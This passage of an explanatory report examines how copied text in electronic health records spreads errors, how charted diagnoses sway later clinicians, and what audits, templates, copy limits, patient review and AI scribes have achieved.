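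### Incidents and a missed spinal haematoma

Incident reports show how copying goes wrong, though not how often. Tsou and colleagues examined 12 events, none of them serious, that health care providers reported to ECRI's patient-safety organisation between 2013 and 2015. In one, a nurse copied the details of one biopsy order into the next and forgot to change the side, so both samples were labelled "left". In another, someone copied a report on a patient's blood vessels into the wrong chart. Staff noticed because the age was wrong and the disease was much worse than they expected.

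Such reports are a poor guide to how often copying harms patients, because someone has to notice the problem, connect it to copying and choose to report it. An obviously wrong age is easier to notice than a plausible sentence that is a few days out of date.

Tsou and colleagues also collected published cases in which patients were harmed. In one, a chemotherapy patient who had previously had a blood clot in the lung was admitted to hospital with diarrhoea and dehydration. The admission note included a plan to give heparin to prevent another clot, but nobody ordered it. After the patient moved to another service, doctors copied the plan into their notes for five days, presumably assuming that the patient was receiving the drug. Shortly after going home, the patient developed a clot in the lung and was readmitted. The copied notes made a planned treatment look like one that was being given,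 and anyone who had checked the medication log could have found the mistake.

The day-by-day account that AHRQ PSNet gives of the injured motorcyclist's case shows how hard it can be to separate copying from other failures.

| Hospital day | Scans and nurses' notes | Doctors' notes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | | The examination includes "moves all extremities" |
| 6 | A scan shows a little blood or fluid near the spinal cord in the neck, but no pressure on the cord | Same examination, with no mention of the scan finding |
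| 7 | He pulls his legs away when a nurse tests them | Same examination |
| 8 | He no longer pulls his legs away | Same examination |
| 9 | He cannot move either leg, and the nurse adds "team aware" | Same examination |
| 10 | | Same examination |
| 13 | A second scan shows a large haematoma (a collection of blood) pressing on the cord, and he has emergency surgery | |

The copied examination hid a change that the nurses had recorded over three days. The progress notes also never mentioned the blood or fluid on the first scan, so a doctor relying on them had no warning that a larger bleed was possible. The nurse may not have told the team, or may have told a team that was not responsible for the patient. If the right doctors knew about the change on day 9, copied text does not explain why they waited until day 13 for another scan.

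The commentary on the case cites research in which attending physicians and residents viewed fewer than 20% of nurses' notes.

The identical entries also made the case harder to investigate, because they do not show whether a doctor tested the man's legs on any of those six days. It is also unclear how much movement he would have kept if the scan had come sooner. The Oregon review would probably not have counted this error, because it had no reference standard for physical examinations.

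### Readmissions and infections

Grattan and colleagues cite research that links heavy copying to readmissions and hospital-acquired infections. They also write that banning copy-paste has been shown to reduce readmissions. The evidence for these links is only correlational.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied readmissions in Taiwan. In *Restricted use of copy and paste in electronic health records*, they used inpatient records to examine whether care improved when doctors could copy less. In their full title, they write only that the restriction "potentially improves healthcare quality". Any drop in readmissions that accompanied the restriction could have another cause, since hospitals change many things over time.

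The evidence on infections is weaker still. Grattan and colleagues cite a study of 50 patients, all of whom had a hospital-acquired condition, a category of complications that includes some infections. Without a comparison group, the study cannot show that copying is more common in the notes of patients who develop complications. It did find more copying in the discharge summaries of patients with longer stays. But a long stay gives staff more old text to reuse and the patient more time to catch an infection, so copying and infections could occur together even if copying had no effect on health.

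### A false diagnosis that lasted for years

Some false entries stay in a chart for years before they affect anyone's care. AHRQ PSNet's *Sloppy and Paste* describes one that began when a clinician wrote "PE" in a note to mean "physical examination". Someone then probably pasted it under past medical history, where doctors read it as "pulmonary embolism", a blood clot in the lung. Others repeatedly copied the supposed diagnosis into later notes.

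Years later, the patient went to an emergency department. Dean recounts that the doctors there believed the history and ordered a CT scan to rule out another clot. Tsou and colleagues, describing what appears to be the same case, add that the patient denied ever having had a pulmonary embolism, and that the emergency physician then searched the chart and found the original "PE". The patient went home, and AHRQ PSNet considers the error harmless. That seems to understate the harm slightly, since the patient had an unnecessary scan that involves radiation.

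The statement was false when it first appeared under past medical history, so no later event would have prompted anyone to update it. Each author who copied it could have discovered the mistake, but only by going back to the first note that mentioned it. In a recent note, it looked like an ordinary item of medical history, with nothing to suggest that it needed checking.

To correct the record, the staff deleted the diagnosis and wrote, "This patient never had a pulmonary embolism." The old notes still contained the error, but a doctor who read one would now also have an explicit correction.

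Charts often lack such a correction after someone removes a penicillin allergy label, which may be one reason staff put so many labels back in the follow-up described earlier. A doctor or nurse who hears about an allergy and finds nothing in the chart has good reason to add it, since penicillin can be dangerous to someone who really is allergic.

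## Does a diagnosis in the chart sway the next clinician?

The misread "PE" looked more like an established fact each time someone copied it, although there was no new evidence about the patient's lungs. Diagnosis momentum is clinicians' tendency to treat a diagnosis as more certain as it passes between them, without new evidence. Croskerry, an emergency physician, described it in a 2003 list of thinking habits that can lead to diagnostic error. According to Relias Media's reprint of that list, *A Catalogue of Cognitive Dispositions to Respond*, diagnostic labels tend to become "stickier and stickier" as patients, paramedics, nurses and physicians pass them on, until a possibility has become definite. Patients can carry a label to a hospital that has never seen the old chart, as some people with a disproved penicillin allergy do.

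### Momentum, anchoring and confirmation bias

Croskerry's list has separate entries for several errors a clinician can make alone. Anchoring is fixing on a striking feature early and adjusting too little to later information. Confirmation bias is looking for evidence that supports a diagnosis instead of evidence that could refute it. Premature closure is accepting a diagnosis before verifying it.

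An invented case shows how diagnostic momentum differs from anchoring, confirmation bias and premature closure. A paramedic writes "?migraine" for a woman with a sudden, severe headache, and the triage nurse leaves out the question mark. The pain peaked within a minute, which suggests bleeding around the brain, but the emergency doctor reads "migraine" and gives this too little weight (anchoring). She asks about earlier migraines but doesn't check for a stiff neck (confirmation bias), and she sends the woman home without a scan (premature closure). Momentum is the change from "?migraine" to "migraine" before the note reaches the doctor. It doesn't require faulty reasoning by the doctor, because even a careful reader would take the nurse's note to be more certain than the paramedic was.

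Researchers find anchoring and confirmation bias hard to tell apart in practice. In *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (a vignette is a short written case), Martínez and Martínez (2026) criticise a Spanish experiment in which a patient's suggested diagnosis influenced doctors. They accept the result but question whether it demonstrates anchoring. An anchor doesn't have to be relevant, so even "you are the 47th patient today" could serve as one, whereas a suggested diagnosis gives the doctor a disease to look for. A doctor who sticks with that diagnosis may have given it too much weight at the start (anchoring) or may have collected only supporting evidence afterwards (confirmation bias), and the final answer would be the same.

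To separate anchoring from confirmation bias, Martínez and Martínez propose varying whether the first piece of information is neutral or names a disease, and whether doctors state their own suspicions before or after seeing it. Researchers would also record which tests the doctors request. It would point to confirmation bias if the doctors mostly requested tests that could support the suggested disease and neglected those that could rule out others. The distinction matters for prevention because considering several diagnoses from the start may be enough to reduce anchoring, while confirmation bias may require a deliberate search for contrary evidence.

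Reviewing cases afterwards also does not settle whether a diagnosis in the chart sways the next clinician. Martínez and Martínez cite an experiment in which even experts on diagnostic error often disagreed about which biases a case showed.

### When is it right to trust an earlier diagnosis?

A clinician can reasonably be swayed by a diagnosis in the chart, as long as they don't count the same evidence more than once. The earlier doctor may have seen a biopsy result or a rash that has since faded, and a clinician who ignored all such evidence would have to repeat every test.

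Bayes' rule shows how large that mistake can be. It works with odds, the chance that the patient has the disease divided by the chance that he doesn't. Each new finding has a likelihood ratio, how many times more common the finding is in people with the disease than in people without it. The updated odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose 20% of patients like this one have the disease, so the odds are 1:4. A doctor notices a finding with a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds become 1:1, a probability of 50%. Two colleagues then copy the finding into their own notes. A reader who takes the three notes for three separate findings multiplies by 4 three times:

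1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16

Odds of 16:1 are a probability of 94%. The correct figure is still 50%, because nobody has examined the patient again.

Few clinicians do this arithmetic, but they can make the same mistake informally. If a doctor diagnosed pneumonia because of a shadow on an X-ray, a later reader who treats the diagnosis and the shadow as separate evidence has counted the shadow twice.

Agreement between doctors is evidence for a diagnosis to the extent that they reached it independently. Suppose a doctor makes a certain diagnosis in 80% of patients who have the disease and 20% of those who don't. The diagnosis then has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it raises the probability of disease from 20% to 50%. If a second, equally good doctor examines the patient without seeing the chart and agrees, the probability rises to 80%, but it stays at 50% if the second doctor always copies the first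 diagnosis.

Many real cases lie in between. If the second doctor copies half the time and judges independently otherwise, she will agree with the first doctor's diagnosis in 90% of the patients who have the disease and 60% of those who don't. Her agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so the probability of disease rises to 60%. To give her note the right weight, a reader would need to know how she reached her conclusion, and a chart seldom makes that clear.

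The reliability of a listed diagnosis also varies by disease. In older patients, between 11% and 40% of listed diagnoses of Parkinson's disease, dementia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease do not meet the accepted criteria, though some of these patients may still have the disease. A reader who believes the list will usually be right, but has good reason to check a diagnosis when the treatment for it isn't working.

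### A true label at triage

*Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) is the largest study of a written label's effect in real care. It covers 108,019 emergency visits to VA hospitals by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. Heart failure can cause this symptom, but so can a pulmonary embolism. Before the doctor sees the patient, a triage nurse enters a reason for the visit. In 4.1% of visits, this entry mentioned heart failure, for example as "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath, congestive heart failure).

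The researchers compared visits to the same doctor and adjusted for the patients' age, other illnesses and several risk factors for clots.

| | Entry mentioned heart failure | Entry did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test, if done | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| Had a blood test for worsening heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot diagnosed during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% |
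| Clot diagnosed within 30 days, including during the visit | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Doctors tested for clots about a third less often when the entry mentioned heart failure. Of the clots diagnosed within 30 days, they found about 7% during the visit in those cases, compared with 21% when the entry didn't mention it.

Every patient in the study had heart failure, so the label was true, and the results are evidence of anchoring, not of an error spreading through the record. Doctors may have wrongly assumed that the known illness explained a new episode of breathlessness. The study covers only one step, from the nurse to the doctor, so it cannot show whether clinicians become more certain of a diagnosis as more people repeat it.

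Testing less would have been reasonable if the labelled patients were less likely to have a clot. They had fewer of the recorded risk factors, such as recent cancer or an earlier clot. Ly and colleagues argue that the labelled patients' risk was still the same as other patients', because the 30-day clot rates hardly differed. But clots were rare, so the labelled patients' true risk could have been anywhere from about a fifth lower to a third higher. The comparison also assumes that clots found within 30 days were already present during the emergency visit, but some may have formed afterwards.

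A patient who suspects a heart problem will probably tell both the nurse and the doctor, so the doctors may have been responding to the patient rather than to the label. The researchers could not rule this out. They expect that anchoring accounts for only a small part of delayed diagnosis overall, and they do not know whether the delays harmed anyone.

### Second opinions on skin biopsies

Randomised experiments avoid most of these problems because the researchers decide who sees the earlier diagnosis. The strongest is *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022). In it, 149 dermatopathologists, who diagnose skin disease under the microscope, each interpreted 18 biopsies that ranged from harmless to invasive melanoma. At least a year later, they interpreted the same 18 again. For a random subset, they also saw another dermatopathologist's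 real diagnosis, which was always either more or less severe than the participant's own first diagnosis. For the other biopsies, the researchers told them that no earlier diagnosis was available.

Specialists sometimes change their minds without any prompting, so the comparison with these other biopsies is needed. Participants were 52% more likely to move to a more severe diagnosis after seeing one, and 38% more likely to move to a less severe diagnosis after seeing one. People who had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all showed a similar pattern. Some participants abandoned a correct diagnosis for an incorrect one.

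This is good evidence that a colleague's written diagnosis can change an expert's judgement, but it doesn't show that second opinions get worse on average when the second doctor sees the first diagnosis. Participants saw only diagnoses that differed from their own, whereas in practice the first doctor will often be right. When two experts disagree about an ambiguous slide, it may also be sensible for one to move towards the other's view.

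Even so, a second opinion influenced by the first is a weaker check on it. Kerr, one of the researchers, suggested in a University of Washington news item that the effects were large because these biopsies are so hard to diagnose. She added that second opinions matter most in such cases.

### Experiments with written cases

The results are less consistent when clinicians diagnose from written cases. *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning* (Staal, Speelman and colleagues, 2022) gave Dutch medical interns, who were still students, six cases written as referral letters from a family doctor. Two letters suggested the correct diagnosis, two suggested a plausible but wrong one, and two only described the main complaint. Cases were randomly assigned to the three kinds of letter. Forty-four interns finished, and the main analysis included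 39 of them.

The interns listed an average of 1.85 possible diagnoses when the letter made no suggestion, 1.52 when it made a correct one and 1.42 when it made a wrong one. Their accuracy did not differ significantly, at 47% without a suggestion, 59% with a correct suggestion and 56% with a wrong one. Each condition had only 78 answers, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

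It is also unclear whether the shorter lists matter. A doctor who has already thought of another disease may find it easier to revise the diagnosis if the patient's condition changes. But a shorter list may leave out only unlikely diseases. The interns wrote their lists only after they had diagnosed all six cases, so the lists may not reflect what they were considering at the time.

The same research group got a very different result with residents. In *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses* (Staal, Alsma and colleagues, 2024), 19 residents read 12 cases, each with a provisional diagnosis supposedly from a colleague. The residents diagnosed 57% of cases correctly when the provisional diagnosis was correct and 20% when it was wrong.

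Some of this gap probably reflects help from the correct suggestions rather than harm from the wrong ones, but the experiment can't separate the two because every case came with a suggestion. Both experiments included a case of ovarian torsion (a twisted ovary) that resembled appendicitis. Among the interns, 17% recognised the torsion with no suggestion, 13% when the letter suggested appendicitis and 50% when it suggested torsion. The wrong diagnosis made little difference in this case because most interns would have missed the torsion anyway.

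An eye tracker recorded what the residents read. Residents who accepted a wrong suggestion did not spend more time on the details that supported it, though one would expect them to if confirmation bias caused the errors. The clearest difference was that residents who rejected a wrong suggestion and found the correct diagnosis looked at the details pointing to it for an average of 6.3 seconds, compared with about 4 seconds in the other groups. Staal and colleagues think that knowledge of the particular disease may have helped these residents notice what did not fit. Residents were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

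Physical therapists face a similar problem when doctors refer patients to them. In *Diagnostic momentum in physical therapy clinical reasoning* (2024), 75 therapists read about a patient with left shoulder pain and warning signs of a heart attack. Some of them also read that an exercise stress test had ruled out a heart attack. Of the therapists who did not see the test result, 31.4% would have referred the patient to another health care provider, compared with 12.5% of those who saw it.

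Despite its title, the study is weak evidence of diagnosis momentum, because a stress test is evidence about the heart. A therapist who takes it into account isn't just deferring to an earlier opinion. A better test would include a version in which the doctor says the problem is not a heart attack but gives no test result. More than two-thirds of the therapists who saw no test result would have treated the shoulder without a referral, which is also troubling.

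Even the way a colleague describes a patient can affect the diagnosis. In *Framing of clinical information affects physicians' diagnostic accuracy* (2019), senior doctors and specialists in training read cases written in two ways with the same objective facts. All of them considered a lung clot when the wording pointed towards it, but only half did when it pointed away. Seniority made no difference. JournalFeed's *Framing Bias* notes that only 69 doctors took part and that, in practice, they could have examined the patient and asked more questions.

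Suggestions can also reassure doctors about a diagnosis they have already made. In three online experiments, each with between 190 and 248 family doctors in England, the doctors gave a first diagnosis and then, in some cases, saw a list of possible diagnoses. The researchers hoped the lists would make the doctors less certain and more open to alternatives, but found no clear effect. In one experiment, doctors could request further information, which was deliberately uninformative, but they rated it as slightly more supportive of their first diagnosis when they had seen a list.

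The researchers suspected that doctors took seeing their own diagnosis on the list as confirmation, so they repeated the experiment with the most likely diagnosis removed. Compared with these new participants, doctors who had seen their own diagnosis on the list tended to ask for less information and become more certain. The researchers describe this only as a potential effect. If it is real, it resembles the double counting in the worked example, because a list that repeats a doctor's own idea adds little or no evidence for it.

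A more consistent result was that doctors who were confident in their first diagnosis asked for less information and changed their minds less often, whether or not they saw a list. A diagnosis in the chart could have the same effects if it makes the reader more confident from the start.

### Labels that describe the person

A label in the chart can also influence care when it has little to do with the current problem. *Diagnostic inequalities relating to physical healthcare among people with mental health conditions*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which nurses read about a patient who might be having a heart attack. On average, they put the probability at 51% if the patient had no mental illness, 50% if he had anxiety and 35% if he had psychosis. In another experiment, 59% of doctors correctly diagnosed a type of anaemia in a patient without depression, compared with 41%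 if the same patient also had depression, though that difference could be due to chance.

The wording of a note can have a similar effect. Researchers randomly assigned 413 medical students and residents to read one of two chart notes about a man with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. Both notes gave the same medical facts, but one used the neutral wording "still has 10/10 pain", while the other said he was "insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'". The second note also included irrelevant details, such as the fact that he had been with friends outside a McDonald's.

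Readers of the negative note had a worse attitude towards the patient, with an average score of 20.3 on a scale from 7 to 35, compared with 25.1. Residents also chose a treatment, and those who read the negative note gave him less intensive pain relief (4.7 compared with 5.3 on a scale from 2 to 7). More than half of the negative note's readers recognised that its author had a negative attitude, so noticing a bias may not be enough to avoid it. The negative phrases came from real records, but the researchers put many of them into one note, which probably made the effect stronger than a typical note's.

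This experiment is about attitudes, not wrong diagnoses, but it is still relevant. Copying a note can preserve its author's opinion of the patient along with the medical facts, and a later reader is even less likely to know what led to that opinion.

### Why the results differ

Experience does not seem to protect clinicians. Wrong suggestions had no measurable effect on the interns' accuracy, while specialists changed their readings of biopsies and senior doctors were as sensitive to wording as junior ones. Staal and colleagues suggest that the interns had seen few patients and had to reason through each case, so they were more likely to notice details that conflicted with the letter. Alternatively, clinicians may rely more on someone else's diagnosis when the case is ambiguous. That would fit the biopsy results, but none of these researchers varied both the difficulty of the cases and the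 experience of the participants.

Written cases could also make the effect look smaller or larger than it is in hospitals. Martínez and Martínez point out that clinicians at work are tired, hurried and often interrupted, which may make them rely more on a ready-made answer. But they can also examine the patient and consult colleagues. Ly and colleagues avoided this problem by studying real emergency departments, but without random assignment they could not be sure that the label caused the difference.

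None of these researchers followed one wrong diagnosis through several clinicians, as a direct test of diagnosis momentum would require. If each of four clinicians in turn has an 80% chance of accepting a wrong diagnosis, it survives all four in 41% of cases. If each repetition makes it more convincing, and the chances rise from 80% to 85%, 90% and 95%, it survives in 58%. An experiment that tests only the first clinician would find 80% in both cases, so it can't show how often the error survives all four.

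Researchers could test whether a charted diagnosis sways the next clinician by setting up chains in which each clinician reads the previous one's note, estimates how likely the diagnosis is, and writes a note for the next. Some chains would start with a wrong diagnosis, and some clinicians would also see what the diagnosis was based on. Tracing real diagnoses that later proved wrong would be more realistic but would miss errors that nobody discovered.

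Clinicians may leave a diagnosis in a chart without believing it, so counting how often it appears would not be enough to show whether it sways them. *How Does It Feel to Have One's Psychiatric Diagnosis Altered?* reports interviews with patients, some of whom had received five to ten psychiatric diagnoses. New clinicians sometimes disagreed with the old diagnoses but left them on the record. One patient still had an open diagnosis of obsessive-compulsive disorder that, by the patient's account, clinicians "mostly have just ignored".

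## Which audits and remedies have worked in clinical records?

A clinician who doubts an old diagnosis can leave it in the chart, while removing it takes time and some confidence that it is wrong. Hospitals have tried to make errors easier to find, harder to copy and less likely to arise. Several remedies have made notes shorter or less repetitive, but there is little evidence that any makes notes more accurate. In none of the evaluations in real care described here were errors counted against a reference standard both with and without the remedy. Only one evaluation, at a hospital in Taiwan, measured effects on patients' health, and its result is hard to interpret.

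### Measuring copied text and checking it

A hospital can easily measure copying if its software tracks the source of each character, as the Oregon hospital's does. But this tracking doesn't show whether the text is true. A doctor who copies an accurate list of past operations gets the same figure as one who copies an equally long plan that is out of date. Grattan and colleagues also warn that when text passes through several notes, the software may credit an author in the middle of the chain instead of the first one. In the "PE" case, the emergency physician understood the mistake only after finding the original note, so tracing the text to a later copy would have been little help.

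To find false statements in a note, someone has to compare it with other records. Grattan and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no automated method existed for checking a note's statements against the primary clinical data. In their own review, they judged that one reviewer could manage at most about 3% of a year's resident notes, even with the copied passages highlighted. To measure the error rate of its notes as a whole, a hospital would have to check the typed text as well as the copied text.

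Routine monitoring seems to be rare. Dean wrote in 2018 that she knew of very few organisations that used source tracking to train clinicians. A physician quoted by MDedge, a medical news site, knew of no practices that audited their records for excessive copying, and saw "little appetite" for a new way of policing doctors. According to Grattan and colleagues, hospitals' own quality reviews often check that the documentation needed for billing exists, not that it is clinically accurate.

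The closest thing to regular monitoring was at the Tri-Service General Hospital in Taipei, which checked 10% of inpatient notes every month for repetition, which software can detect, but not for errors. Several of the researchers who reported on the monitoring worked in the hospital's medical records department.

An audit also has no effect until somebody acts on it. Grattan and colleagues suggest giving clinicians figures on their own copying, and checking for copied errors whenever a hospital investigates harm to a patient. Individual feedback makes most sense where a few people do most of the copying. Tsou and colleagues report that this was the case in the VA's records two decades ago, when 4.2% of authors produced more than 80% of the copied examinations. Individual feedback would be harder in the Oregon intensive care unit, where every note in the review contained copied text.

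### Showing where text came from

ECRI convened software companies, clinicians, professional bodies and safety experts as the Partnership for Health IT Patient Safety. In February 2016, the Partnership released four recommendations on copying, which Tsou and colleagues describe.

| Recommendation | Reason | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Make copied text easy to identify | Authors can find it and check it before they finish the note | Colours and fonts can clutter a note, and some hospitals said the feature slowed their systems |
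| Make its source available | Authors can see who wrote the text, when and in what context | Most systems needed new software |
| Train staff | Staff learn what they may copy and what alternatives they have | Staff may find ways around the rules |
| Monitor copying | The hospital can find unsafe habits and see whether its other measures work | Few systems had the tools |

The Partnership's members chose these measures by reviewing the literature and incident reports, then ranking possible solutions for feasibility, importance and impact. The recommendations therefore rest on expert judgement, and Tsou and colleagues do not report any trial testing whether marking copied text reduces errors. A US government report from around that time found that only 24% of organisations had even a policy on copying.

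Marking copied text may not help much on its own. In the Oregon residents' notes, half of the text was copied, so a reader would see half of it highlighted. Most of the highlighted passages would be correct, and a reader who found nothing wrong in the first few might stop checking.

Displaying the date when text was first written may be more useful. Tsou and colleagues describe a physician who told the family of a comatose patient that the patient had recently had surgery. The progress notes had described the patient as two days out of surgery every day for five and a half weeks. The family lost trust in the physician and never regained it. If the software had shown when the phrase was first written, the mistake would have been obvious.

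Dates help less when a statement was false from the start. In another case that Tsou and colleagues collected, a clinician recorded that a feverish infant had not been exposed to tuberculosis, although the child had recently been in a country where the disease is common. Clinicians copied the statement at later visits over two weeks, until an emergency department diagnosed tuberculous meningitis, an infection around the brain that left the child with lasting disabilities. A date would have shown only that the statement was a few days old. To doubt it, a reader would have needed to know what the first clinician had asked the parents, and a record of authors and times does not include that.

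### Blocking notes that repeat too much

A hospital can also ban copying. In the simple model of how errors accumulate, this would lower *r*, the rate at which existing errors produce new ones. Grattan and colleagues write that bans have not lasted. The main evidence that restrictions reduce readmissions comes from the Taipei hospital, which limited copying but did not ban it completely.

From July 2016, software at the hospital compared each new progress note with earlier ones and blocked it from being saved if the similarity was above 70%. Cheng and colleagues used 167,736 discharge records to compare the six months before the change with the two and a half years after it. They counted patients as readmitted if they returned within 14 days with the same diagnosis.

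| Period | Copying | Readmissions | Discharge summaries finished within three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2016 (before the restriction) | 35.7% | 3.46% | 93.7% |
| July 2016 to May 2017 | 26.6% | 2.68% | 90.6% |
| June to September 2017 | 22.8% | 0.86% | 91.8% |
| September 2017 to December 2018 | 21.8% | 0.81% | 92.6% |

The restriction probably reduced copying, although the rate was already falling in the first half of 2016, when the hospital was preparing staff for the new policy. It also seems to have delayed paperwork for a while. In May 2017, doctors finished only 87.6% of discharge summaries on time.

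The effect on readmissions is much less certain. The hospital had no comparison group, and the timing does not fit well. Readmissions fell most between the second and third periods in the table, yet copying was rising by almost three percentage points a month during the third. Cheng and colleagues found that months with more copying tended to precede months with more readmissions, but two figures that both fall over three years will usually be correlated even if neither affects the other.

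Other changes could explain the drop in readmissions. The hospital began using electronic medication notes in 2017 and counts 2017 and 2018 as its first years with a full electronic record. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the way staff give medication and assess patients before discharge may affect readmissions. The hospital may also have changed how it recorded them. A fall of more than three-quarters would be a surprisingly large benefit from a change in how doctors write notes, especially as deaths and length of stay hardly changed.

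No one measured whether the notes became more accurate, either. Cheng and colleagues say that they did not assess the accuracy of uncopied text, and that doctors who type more may make more typing mistakes. Doctors can also meet a similarity limit without correcting anything. If the software measures the share of matching words, a note with 300 copied words passes once the doctor adds 130 new ones, even if the copied words contain an error.

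This policy's effect seems to have lasted too well to be called "not durable". Copying rose for a few months in mid-2017, after doctors had got used to the restriction, but then settled well below its original level. It peaked again in February 2018, when fewer staff were working over the Chinese New Year holiday, and in May, when new trainees arrived. Cheng and colleagues conclude that hospitals need to keep training people after such a policy begins.

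Complete bans have probably worked less well. Some hospitals have disabled copy-paste, but according to MDedge, doctors found ways around the block. They have a strong reason to do so, since a ban removes a time-saving tool without reducing the number of notes they have to write. In one survey that Tsou and colleagues cite, 82% of physicians said copying should continue. The value of copying also varies between specialties, so Corby and colleagues think a single policy for a whole health system would be difficult to write.

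Narrower rules might meet less resistance. The experts Tsou and colleagues consulted agreed that nobody should copy text from one patient's chart into another's. Blocking only this kind of copying would leave daily notes unaffected and could prevent mistakes like the one that put a woman's hysterectomy into her husband's record.

### Shorter templates with training

Redesigned templates have better evidence than bans, at least for their effect on the text of notes. In *A Prescription for Note Bloat*, Kahn, Stewart and colleagues (2018) tested one at four US teaching hospitals. Previously, doctors let the software insert all recent results. The new template inserted much less and gave doctors prompts to complete, such as "Pertinent labs include…", so that they had to decide which results mattered. It ended with a checklist of easily forgotten items, such as whether the patient still needs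 a urinary catheter. The hospitals also gave short lectures on note-writing, and interns (first-year residents) could choose whether to use the template.

Kahn and colleagues compared 200 notes from late 2013 with 199 from spring 2014. At the three hospitals that measured length, the average note shrank from 361 lines to 265. The share of notes that included only relevant results rose from 29% to 63%. Interns also signed their notes more than an hour earlier in the day, but that benefit may not be general. In an earlier study that Kahn and colleagues cite, children's doctors wrote shorter notes with a simplified template but finished them later.

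The notes' average accuracy rating also rose from 3.8 to 4.1 out of 5 after the change. This was the closest the trial came to measuring errors, but it is weak evidence. The graders were senior doctors involved in the project who knew which notes came from after the change, and they rated how accurate each note seemed rather than counting mistakes. Three of them graded each note, and their agreement on the total quality score was poor, at 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement.

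Interns also improve during their first year, with or without a new template. Kahn and colleagues point out that in spring 2014, notes written with the template were still about a quarter shorter than those written without it. But the interns who chose the template may already have cared more about writing concisely.

The template alone cannot explain why results differed between hospitals. In San Diego, only 21% of the later notes used it, and notes did not get shorter. In Iowa, 79% used it, but none of the nine quality scores improved significantly. The clearest gains were in Los Angeles and San Francisco, where staff had designed the template. Kahn and colleagues suspect that it suited those hospitals better and that doctors there were more willing to adopt it.

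*Reducing Copy and Paste in Progress Notes*, by Sridharan and Dungarani, describes one of two smaller projects that measured copying directly. A Johns Hopkins hospital in Maryland used a note template that carries forward only the assessment and plan, with a prompt to edit them. The sections for the patient's account and the examination start empty each day. Within 30 days, the average copied share of a note fell from 34% to 21%.

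A template like this could have helped the injured motorcyclist whose notes repeated "moves all extremities" for six days, because his doctors would have started each morning with an empty examination section. It would do less to prevent the errors the Oregon reviewer found, since most were in the assessment and plan, which the Maryland template still copies.

The other project achieved much less. *Less Is More*, by Fish and Nguyen, reports on a new template and a teaching session for interns at a large New York hospital in 2025. The copied share fell from 49% to 45%, and the average note became only 3% shorter. Fish and Nguyen compared July to September 2025 with the same months of 2024, so both groups of interns were equally new to the job. That makes the comparison fairer than Kahn and colleagues' comparison, though the templates also differed. Fish and Nguyen concluded that a redesign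 is not enough without continued training and a better way to archive old information.

### Patients who read and correct their notes

Since April 2021, US federal rules have required that patients get quick online access to their records, including clinicians' notes, with few exceptions. Vanka, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes*, held group discussions with 27 patients and doctors about what such notes should look like. One patient had stopped a pharmacist from supplying the wrong drug by reading out the doctor's note.

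Getting a mistake corrected is harder. Another patient had to put it on a to-do list for appointments and said it takes "a lot of time and a lot of effort". This patient thought each clinician assumes the previous one has checked the history. The suggested remedy was for clinicians to ask patients whether the recorded history is right and invite them to send a message if they later see something wrong. Vanka and colleagues included checking the history in their guidelines, but they collected opinions and did not test whether the advice reduces errors.

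In the simple model, patients would raise the catch rate *c*. If staff catch 5% of errors per session and patients independently catch another 5%, the combined rate is almost 10%, and a record settles at about two errors instead of four. This assumes every error a patient notices gets corrected, but many of the parents who found errors in their child's record never reported them.

US patients also have a legal right under the HIPAA privacy rule to request an amendment to their record. The provider can refuse, for instance if it considers the entry accurate and complete. The patient can then submit a statement of disagreement, which the provider must attach or link to the disputed entry.

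This arrangement has an advantage over silent deletion because a later reader can see that the entry is disputed and ask about it. But someone who reads a copy of the same sentence in another note may never see the patient's objection.

### AI scribes that draft the note

An AI scribe reduces the need for copying because it drafts a new note from the conversation with the patient. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues studied a scribe used at 14 emergency departments of a US health system between May 2024 and June 2025 (*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, 2026). Text copied from earlier records appeared in 9.4% of notes written with the scribe and 18.3% of other notes.

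Clinicians chose whether to use the scribe for each note, and they used it for fewer than a tenth of all notes. Kashiouris and colleagues think some may have reserved it for patients who could describe their problem clearly. Such patients may also need less background from old notes, so part of the difference might have existed without the scribe. The new template does not explain the difference, because all the clinicians had it.

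Less copying does not necessarily mean fewer errors. With the scribe, clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per note, so the scribe replaced some of their own writing as well as copied text. Kashiouris and colleagues did not assess whether the notes were accurate, complete, or free of hallucinations (statements the software made up).

For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), doctors at a Californian health system checked 356 AI-drafted notes on their own patients for errors in the summer of 2024, usually on the same day as the visit. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and details from the conversation that were wrong or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. In 5.3% of the drafts, the doctor judged that an error could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it.

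Some of these mistakes could easily have become lasting entries in a chart. One draft wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes. Another listed an anxiety drug that the patient's spouse was taking. A third left out a scan the doctor had discussed.

The percentages describe drafts, not signed notes, and doctors are supposed to correct a draft before signing it. The amount they edit varies widely. One doctor changed an average of 1.9% of the words, and another changed 69.3%. The software company supplied figures for 960 drafts, of which 14.9% went into the record unedited. If serious errors were as common in those drafts as in the reviewed ones, about 8 in every 1,000 notes would be unedited drafts containing a serious error. The true number of signed notes with serious errors could be lower, because doctors may leave a draft alone because they have read it and found it correct, or higher,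 because an edited note can still contain an error.

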